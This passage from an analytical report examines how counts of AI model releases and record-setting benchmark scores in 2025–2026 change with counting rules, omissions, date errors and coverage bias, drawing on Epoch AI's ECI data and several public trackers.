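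The report's main finding is that the pace doubled, from six releases in the last quarter of 2025 to at least 12, but its table has only three rows for that earlier quarter. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table has at least 11 scored models from the same three months, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The report also gives an average of about three releases a week, but 12 releases in 13 weeks is less than one a week. In a later article, Digital Applied counted more than 20 "production models" from four labs between January and May. The later count could be correct under a different rule, but it can't be compared with the first.

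LM Market Cap's total is larger partly because it counts pricing options as separate models. For 26 October it lists GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Terra Pro and a "(batch)" copy of each, so two names are counted as four releases. Other models have a second row marked "(free)". Removing these suffixes before counting would be easy and would keep new discounts from being counted as new models.

Catalogue totals can also be mistaken for release rates. LLM Stats' *AI Updates Today* advertises "242+ model releases" under the heading "The Pace of AI Development", but that total covers every release in the catalogue, however old. If it were read as one quarter's output, it would be four times the highest figure in the table.

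A list can include the right models but put some of them in the wrong quarter. The *AI Model Release Dashboard* from Evertune, a company that sells marketing software, dates Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash one day earlier than Epoch AI does. The consistent one-day difference suggests a time-zone error. If a database stores a date as midnight Greenwich time, a browser in New York may show the previous day. A model released on 1 April would then appear under 31 March and count towards the first quarter. Evertune's *AI Model Release Tracker* also counts things that aren't models, and its 123 entries include a save button in Google's search results.

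### Old models that lists forget

The growth figures for 2023 to 2025 differ even more than the totals, ranging from 1.6 times to 23 times. LLM Gateway's 23-fold rise is the easiest to explain, because its catalogue contains only models that customers can use now. When the gateway stops offering a 2023 model, that year's total falls. *AI models released in 2023* has eight entries, three of which are speech models, and omits Claude 2, Llama 2 and PaLM 2.

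A timeline that never deletes anything can have the same bias. Someone who starts a list in 2026 will log each small update as it comes out, but fill in earlier years from memory and other people's lists. The list will include GPT-4 but probably not a minor model that a few companies used briefly in 2023.

Suppose companies release 60 models a year. A compiler working at the end of the third year finds 90% of that year's models, 60% of the previous year's and 30% of those from the year before. The list shows 18, 36 and 54 releases for the three years, in order. Releases appear to triple in two years only because the compiler found a larger share of the recent models.

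More generally, if $n_y$ models came out in year $y$ and the list contains a share $c_y$ of them, measured growth between two years is

$$\frac{c_2\,n_2}{c_1\,n_1}.$$

A fourfold rise like Baykar's could mean that releases quadrupled while coverage stayed the same, or that releases and coverage both doubled, and the totals alone don't show which.

A list can undercount releases from its last few months because compilers take time to add new models. Dataku's count fell from 89 releases in the last quarter of 2024 to 54 in the second quarter of 2025, and its blog post announced that the industry had passed "peak model". Part of the fall may be due to models that had not yet been added. In the post's own breakdown, community groups and individuals also account for 26 of the 35 lost releases. Major labs went from 12 releases to 10, a drop too small to suggest a peak and decline.

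Still, the *Models Table* also has slightly fewer models for 2025 than for 2024, which weakly supports Dataku's view that releases across the whole field had levelled off, even as the companies on the shorter lists released more. Whether AI models are coming out faster can therefore depend on whether the count covers seven leading companies or everyone who trains a model.

Counting only models that people are unlikely to forget reduces the bias. Keenable did this with 27 models that had taken first place on another website's benchmark index. The average of the last five gaps between new leaders fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. Forgotten minor models can't explain the fall, but the rise is a reason to doubt forecasts such as Segreto's, in which the industry reaches one release a day around 2029 if its trend continues.

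Segreto is also somewhat suspicious of that forecast, and the company figures show why. Extrapolating from Google's fastest year gives a daily release by 2029, but the average gap between Google's releases widened in 2026, and if that trend continues, Google will never reach daily releases. Baykar's and Segreto's lists also differ on how much the industry sped up in 2026. If releases continue at the 2026 pace so far, Baykar's count will rise by 12% over 2025 and Segreto's by nearly 80%.

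A better remedy is to save a copy of the list at the end of each year and compare the totals in those copies. As a partial substitute, a researcher could use LLM Gateway's second date to count only the models it added within, say, a month of release. This would exclude old models added later, but it wouldn't restore models that the gateway has removed.

### SwiftAlerts and the missing Meta model

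SwiftAlerts published its analysis on 20 June 2026 to test the claim that only Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up. The original post by Mollick (2026) also covered products and "harnesses" (the software built around a model), so counting models tests only part of it. SwiftAlerts included a release if it was a "distinct, publicly available frontier or flagship model or major version bump".

| Company | Releases since January 2023 | Releases in the latest four quarters |
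|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 |
| Google | 8 | 4 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 |

SwiftAlerts concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI were accelerating and the other three weren't. It described Meta as "in decline", with no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025.

But Meta had released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, more than ten weeks before the analysis came out. The launch was hard to miss. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presented the model as the first in a new series, and Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called it a bellwether for Meta's multibillion-dollar investment in AI.

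SwiftAlerts probably left out Muse Spark because it was looking for another Llama, since it describes Meta's releases as "Llama 1 through 4". Its rule requires public availability, and anyone in a supported country could use Muse Spark in Meta's app or on its website. NewsX (2026) reported that only select users could try the API, but the rule doesn't mention an API. Capability doesn't explain the omission either. SwiftAlerts says it counted Gemini up to 3.5 and DeepSeek up to V4, and in Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, Muse Spark scored 154.6, compared with 154.9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 149.7 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

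Another problem with that description is that Llama 1 to 4 should be four releases, not seven. SwiftAlerts would get seven if it also counted Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, which came out in July, September and December 2024, but its rule excludes point releases. The table shows Meta's pace with both problems fixed, assuming those three were the extra models.

| Models counted for Meta | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 |
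|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 4 with 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| The same, with Muse Spark | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 1 to 4 and Muse Spark only | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With Muse Spark added, Meta appears to have slowed down a lot rather than stopped. Also applying the rule against point releases removes most of the slowdown. Llama 3, Llama 4 and Muse Spark each came out in April, a year apart.

Adding the missing row barely changes the industry total, which rises from 44 to 45. One more row would make little difference for Anthropic either, since six or seven releases in a year both look like a fast pace. But for a company that releases one flagship a year, one missing row reduces the annual count from one to zero. Claims that a company has stopped releasing models therefore need a separate search for releases the list missed, starting with the company's own announcements.

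Segreto made the same mistake a month later, writing that Meta had gone 15 months without a frontier language model. By then, two releases were missing. Fortune (2026) reported the launch of Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, a week before Segreto's data ends. Segreto had compared the dates with LLM Gateway's timeline and the developers' announcements, but checking the dates of listed releases doesn't reveal missing ones.

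SwiftAlerts' conclusion about Anthropic and OpenAI holds up better, although its own counts are weak evidence. SwiftAlerts says that Anthropic's annual rate roughly tripled to six and OpenAI's more than doubled to five, which implies that each started at about two a year. If eight releases fell at random into two equal periods, at least six would land in the later one about 14% of the time. For at least five out of seven, the chance is about 23%. Companies plan their launches, so real releases are probably more evenly spaced than this, and increases this large are less likely to occur by chance. Segreto's list, which has its own rule for what counts, also shows both companies speeding up. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 35.

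Google is harder to classify. SwiftAlerts says that it was almost flat through 2025 and then "sprinted" in the second quarter of 2026, finishing only one release a year behind OpenAI. That could also count as acceleration, but Segreto found that the gaps between Google's releases had grown longer in 2026. The headline that two companies were accelerating and three weren't depends on how Google is classified, which the two lists don't settle.

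To its credit, SwiftAlerts published its rule and named most of the models it counted, which made these problems possible to find. It warned that reasonable people would draw the line elsewhere, and said that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often could produce the same pattern as self-improving AI. It also included a section on what would prove the argument wrong. ARK's medians come with no list of models or rule for counting them, so readers could miss a similar omission in its data.

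A list can include all of a company's models and still give a misleading release rate if it splits them between two provider names. LM Market Cap has one provider called "Meta", with eight models and none in the past 90 days, and another called "meta", with nine models and seven in the past 90 days. The dashboard compares each provider's recent monthly rate with its overall rate, and labels both "Decelerating". The rate for "Meta" has dropped from 0.9 models a month to zero because new models are listed under "meta". The rate for "meta" has dropped from 3.0 to 2.3, but its overall rate covers only a short, busy period. Comparing the recent rate of 2.3 for "meta" with the overall rate of 0.9 for "Meta" would suggest that the company was releasing models faster than before.

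## April to June 2026 counted under several rules

Applying several rules to one list can show how much the rule alone matters, whereas totals from different people's lists also reflect differences in companies, dates and omissions. Epoch AI's table of ECI scores from 1 September 2026 is suitable for this because it gives a date and a score for every model.

The table lists 24 models for the second quarter of 2026. It omits some releases because Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and concentrates on models that could plausibly be at the frontier. For example, DeepSeek released V4 Flash on the same day as V4 Pro, but the April version of V4 Flash has no score.

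### The 24 models

In the table below, "company best" means a model beat every earlier model from the same company. "Near record" means it beat the standing record or came within five points of it. "Record" means it took the lead.

| Date | Model | Company | ECI | Company's earlier best | Record to beat | Rules passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Gemma 4 31B | Google | 142.40 | 154.61 | 158.55 | |
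| 7 April | GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 150.85 | 146.20 | 158.55 | Company best |
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta | 152.56 | 133.03 | 158.55 | Company best |
| 14 April | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | Alibaba | 145.03 | 149.37 | 158.55 | |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 155.93 | 154.98 | 158.55 | Company best, near record |
| 17 April | Grok 4.3 Beta | xAI | 149.16 | 152.09 | 158.55 | |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 151.00 | 148.22 | 158.55 | Company best |
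| 20 April | Qwen 3.6 Max | Alibaba | 149.33 | 149.37 | 158.55 | |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 158.67 | 158.55 | 158.55 | Near record |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.71 | 158.55 | 158.55 | All three |
| 24 April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 149.24 | 146.47 | 161.71 | Company best |
| 27 April | Qwen 3.6 Flash | Alibaba | 144.15 | 149.37 | 161.71 | |
| 28 April | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | 142.51 | 135.33 | 161.71 | Company best |
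| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | OpenAI | 143.56 | 161.71 | 161.71 | |
| 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 154.43 | 154.61 | 161.71 | |
| 19 May | Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 153.55 | 149.37 | 161.71 | Company best |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 157.73 | 155.93 | 161.71 | Company best, near record |
| 1 June | MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 147.76 | 146.78 | 161.71 | Company best |
| 2 June | Qwen3.7-Plus | Alibaba | 148.30 | 153.55 | 161.71 | |
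| 4 June | Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 143.11 | 107.21 | 161.71 | Company best |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.48 | 157.73 | 161.71 | All three |
| 12 June | Kimi K2.7 Code | Moonshot | 150.52 | 151.00 | 162.48 | |
| 16 June | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 152.02 | 150.85 | 162.48 | Company best |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 155.87 | 162.48 | 162.48 | |

GPT-5.5 also beat the old record, by 0.12 points. But GPT-5.5 Pro was released the same day and scored higher, so the table lists only GPT-5.5 Pro as setting a new record and a new best score for OpenAI.

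### From 24 releases to two

The next table totals the rows and gives the same counts for the previous quarter. A launch is everything one company released on one day. The last column is the 91 days of the second quarter divided by the count.

| Rule | January to March | April to June | Days per release, April to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | 17 | 24 | 3.8 |
| Every launch | 15 | 23 | 4.0 |
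| Company best | 10 | 13 | 7.0 |
| Near record, by model | 7 | 5 | 18.2 |
| Near record, by launch | 6 | 4 | 22.8 |
| Record | 2 | 2 | 45.5 |

Depending on the counting rule, a new model came out every four days or every six and a half weeks from April to June 2026. The two counts differ by a factor of 12, although they use the same dates and scores.

Whether the pace of releases changed also depends on the rule. From the first quarter to the second, the number of models rose by 41%, the number of near-record models fell from seven to five, and the number of records stayed at two. The fall from seven to five could easily be chance. But a writer could find a defensible rule to show that releases were speeding up, slowing down or holding steady.

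The company-best rule counts Mistral Medium 3.5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which were more than 18 points below the record, but leaves out Claude Sonnet 5, which scored higher than nine of the 13 models that passed. A company with a weak earlier model can pass easily, while one that has just released a very strong model may not pass again for months. The rule is useful for measuring how often each company improves on its own work, but calling the 13 models "frontier" would be misleading.

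It is also sensitive to tiny differences. Qwen 3.6 Max fell 0.04 points short of its company's best score, and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell 0.18 points short of its own company's best. In the mid-2026 version of the scores, which Epoch AI used to measure how long models had led, Qwen 3.6 Max was 0.38 points ahead of Alibaba's earlier best and would have counted.

The five-point margin for near-record models is also a choice. A three-point margin would exclude Claude Opus 4.8, and a six-point margin would include Muse Spark, which was 5.99 points behind. On the mid-2026 scores, Muse Spark was only 3.3 points behind, so it would have passed the five-point test.

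At least one model's quarter depends on which date is used. Epoch AI's September data dates Qwen 3.6 Plus to 31 March, but the mid-2026 table gives its publication date as 1 April. Using the April date for this model alone would change the first- and second-quarter totals from 17 and 24 to 16 and 25, and the company-best counts from 10 and 13 to 9 and 14.

The mean gap between releases differs slightly from days per release because it ignores the days before the first release and after the last. The 13 company-best launches run from 7 April to 16 June, so their mean gap is 70/12, or 5.8 days, compared with 7.0 days per release. The four near-record launches have a mean gap of 18 days, compared with 22.8 days per release. The two measures nearly agree over several years, but anyone comparing two lists over one quarter should check that both use the same measure.

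### How many close pairs to expect by chance

Many of the 24 models came out within days of each other. To judge whether companies were timing their launches to coincide, one needs to know how many close pairs would occur if they weren't.

Suppose two releases each fall at a random moment in a period of $T$ days. Draw a square with sides of length $T$ and plot the first release's time across and the second's time up. The two are within $w$ days of each other if the point lies in a band around the diagonal. The two triangles outside the band fit together into a smaller square with sides of $T-w$, so the chance of a close pair is

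$$p = 1-\left(1-\frac{w}{T}\right)^2.$$

A list of $n$ releases contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The expected number of close pairs is therefore

$$E = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{w}{T}\right)^2\right].$$

For a 7-day window in a 91-day quarter, $p$ is about 14.8%. Twenty-four releases make 276 pairs, so about 41 pairs should be within a week of each other by chance. Five releases make 10 pairs, so the expected number is about 1.5.

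All 24 releases fell on weekdays. Placing them at random on the quarter's 65 weekdays, instead of on any day, raises the chance for each pair to 16.2%. The table gives both versions.

| Rule | Releases | Pairs within 7 days | Expected from the formula | Expected on random weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | 24 | 51 | 40.8 | 44.7 |
| Every launch | 23 | 43 | 37.4 | 41.0 |
| Company best | 13 | 13 | 11.5 | 12.6 |
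| Near record, by model | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Near record, by launch | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Record | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The launch dates show no sign that companies bunched their launches together. When GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro count as one launch, there are 43 close pairs, compared with 41 expected on random weekdays. When they count separately, there are 51, compared with 45 expected. Chance alone typically shifts the number of pairs by about six.

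Same-day launches tend to attract the most comment. The 23 launches make 233 pairs from different companies. If launches fell on random weekdays, 3.6 of those pairs would share a date on average. Only two did: Kimi K2.6 with Qwen 3.6 Max, and Gemini 3.5 Flash with Qwen3.7-Max.

April had 12 of the 23 launches. If launches were spread at random across the three months, at least one month would have 12 or more about one time in seven. This is weak evidence of bunching, and it is weaker still if someone picked out April only after seeing the data.

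A broad list will always look crowded because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of releases. If a compiler doubles the length of a list by adding smaller models, the expected number of close pairs roughly quadruples. Take a release in the middle of the quarter. Any other release has a chance of 14/91 of being within a week of it, so with 23 others, the chance that all of them miss is

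$$\left(\frac{77}{91}\right)^{23} \approx 2\%.$$

With only four others, the chance is 51%. A journalist with the list of 24 can almost always find a launch to describe as a reply to another, while one with the list of five can do so about half the time. The same caution applies to the cluster Artificial Analysis reported in July.

Short lists avoid this problem, but four launches should produce about one close pair by chance, so even three close pairs would be only mild evidence of coordination. A convincing test would fix the inclusion rule and the window in advance, merge same-day launches from one company, and cover several years.

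### Gaps between records

Two records in a quarter are too few to measure a typical gap, so a longer series is better. Epoch AI's September data has 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The 12 gaps between them, in order, are 96, 104, 16, 55, 58, 61, 42, 23, 56, 28, 49 and 47 days. They total 635 days, with a mean of 53 and a median of 52.

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. So Fable 5.1 probably set a record on 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5, and Astra broke it two days later, going by its announcement date. Adding these two gaps would lower the mean to about 52 days and leave the median unchanged. A short study that included only one of them would give a very different estimate of the pace.

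Some of the 13 records were small improvements. o3-pro beat o3 by 0.45 points, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29, and Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.77. All three drop out if a new record must be at least one point higher than the last one that counted. The table shows the effect of different minimum gains, starting from o1-mini.

| Minimum gain | Records | Mean gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
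| Any | 13 | 53 days | 52 days |
| 1 point | 10 | 65 days | 56 days |
| 2 points | 8 | 84 days | 96 days |
| 5 points | 5 | 147 days | 130 days |

A one-point minimum changes the median by only four days, because it mostly merges a few pairs of shorter gaps into long ones. A two-point minimum nearly doubles the median. It excludes Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was 1.96 points above o1, but includes GPT-5.2 Pro, which was 2.01 points above Gemini 3 Pro. The scores don't justify treating those two gains differently, so a study that uses a minimum gain should report results for several minimums.

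A one-point minimum reduces the number of records in the second quarter of 2026 from two to one. So does switching to the mid-2026 scores, on which Fable 5 set no record. But ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had listed Fable 5 first around the time of its release, with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro.

### Overlapping confidence intervals

The intervals around the scores are another reason to be careful with small gains. GPT-5.5 Pro's 90% interval runs from about 159.0 to 164.9, and Fable 5's from 159.3 to 165.8. Among the 13 record-setters, the only consecutive pair whose intervals don't overlap is o1-mini and o1. (GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch AI uses it to fix the scale, at exactly 150, but that value lies inside the intervals of the models before and after it.)

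More than one of the records may have been real. Two 90% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant, because the two scores are unlikely to both be far off in opposite directions. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, a rough calculation gives about a 90% probability that GPT-5.5 Pro is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Pro, and about a 60% probability that Fable 5 is better than GPT-5.5 Pro.

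The errors probably aren't independent, since models share many benchmarks. Epoch AI calculated its intervals by resampling the data to produce 500 alternative versions of the scores. The best test would be to count how often Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro in those versions. A researcher could also count the records in each version and report the range, which would show the uncertainty that a single number leaves out.

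A much stricter rule counts a new record only if its interval lies entirely above that of the last record counted. With GPT-5 treated as exactly 150, six of the 13 records remain: o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. None is from April to June 2026, though the best score rose by almost four points in those months.

### Epoch AI's four ways of preparing the data

These choices would be a serious problem for research on AI progress if estimates of progress were as sensitive to them as release counts are. Epoch AI tested for this in its April 2026 report on whether AI capabilities had accelerated. It prepared the data for each of its measures in four ways:

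- **Records:** include only models that set a record.
- **Named releases:** include the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, and leave out minor variants.
- **Daily maximum:** record the best score available on each day, which stays flat until a new record.
- **Daily interpolation:** draw a straight line from each record to the next and read off a value for each day.

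The daily maximum and linear interpolation give different values for 1 April 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 158.55 on 5 March, and GPT-5.5 Pro raised it to 161.71 on 23 April, 49 days later. The daily maximum for 1 April is 158.55, because no better model was available yet. The interpolated value is 160.29, because 1 April is 27 days into the 49-day gap between the two records.

Interpolation addresses the effect of release frequency on the daily maximum. Suppose developers' underlying capability rises steadily at $r$ points a day, and every $g$ days someone releases a model that is fully up to date. The best public model is $rg$ points behind just before each release and $rg/2$ points behind on average. At 14 points a year, the average gap is 1.9 points if releases are 100 days apart and about 1 point if they are 50 days apart. Going from 100 to 50 days would therefore add nearly a point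 to the daily maximum, on average, even if the underlying capability kept rising at the same rate. The interpolated line is the same for both intervals in this example.

Fits that weight each release equally have a similar problem, because periods with many releases influence the result more than periods with few. Epoch AI therefore measured prediction errors both per release and per day when it used records or named releases.

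For each version of the data, Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data and checked the curve's predictions against later data, mainly over the following six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether leaving out single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, changed which curve did best.

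The broad conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data. The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit best overall, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. Several other curves fit individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

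The choice of benchmark mattered more, since the fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggested that recent training hadn't focused on such conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training is easier. Agreement across four versions of the same scores does not show that progress also accelerated in other kinds of work.

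### Why the trend is steadier than the count

A record count is like the number of steps in a staircase, and the rate of progress is like its slope. Replacing two small steps with one large one changes the number of steps but not the height of the stairs or the floor space they cover. In symbols, if the average record adds $\bar{d}$ points and the mean gap is $\bar{g}$ days, the average rate of progress from first record to last is

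$$\frac{\bar{d}}{\bar{g}}.$$

Leaving out small records raises both $\bar{d}$ and $\bar{g}$. With all 13 record-setters, the mean gain is 2.2 points and the mean gap is 53 days. With a five-point minimum, they rise to 6.3 points and 147 days. Both nearly triple, so their ratio hardly changes.

Fitting a straight line to the 13 records confirms this, giving a growth rate of 14.2 points a year. The rate is 14.1 with a one-point minimum, 14.2 with a two-point minimum and 14.7 with a five-point minimum, although the last leaves only five records. Removing o1-mini, the first point in the series, lowers the original estimate only slightly, to 13.9.

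An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, found a similar growth rate despite some differences in the data. It dated the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9 April instead of 31 March, and it put GPT-5.2 two points below Gemini 3 Pro, while the September data puts GPT-5.2 slightly ahead. It estimated that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, with a 90% range of 13 to 18, which includes the September estimate of 14. The estimated size and timing of the acceleration were much less certain. Growth could have sped up by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1, at any point from March 2023 to August 2024.

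The trend is also less sensitive to date errors than a record count. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method on which the ECI is based, which calculates scores from benchmark results without using time or training compute. A wrong date therefore moves a model sideways on the chart but leaves its score unchanged. A nine-day error, as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is small in a 635-day series, but it is more than half of the 16-day gap between that model and o3.

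This stability has been shown here only for rules that select models at or near the top. A line through all 24 models from the second quarter, including small and cheap ones, would measure something else. More frequent releases can also inflate the record, because the highest of several scores with measurement error tends to be an overestimate. GPT-5.5 Pro's interval implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. If three equally good models each had an independent error of that size, the highest score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. Interpolating between records does not correct this bias, but the bias is small compared with the 26-point rise in the record from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.
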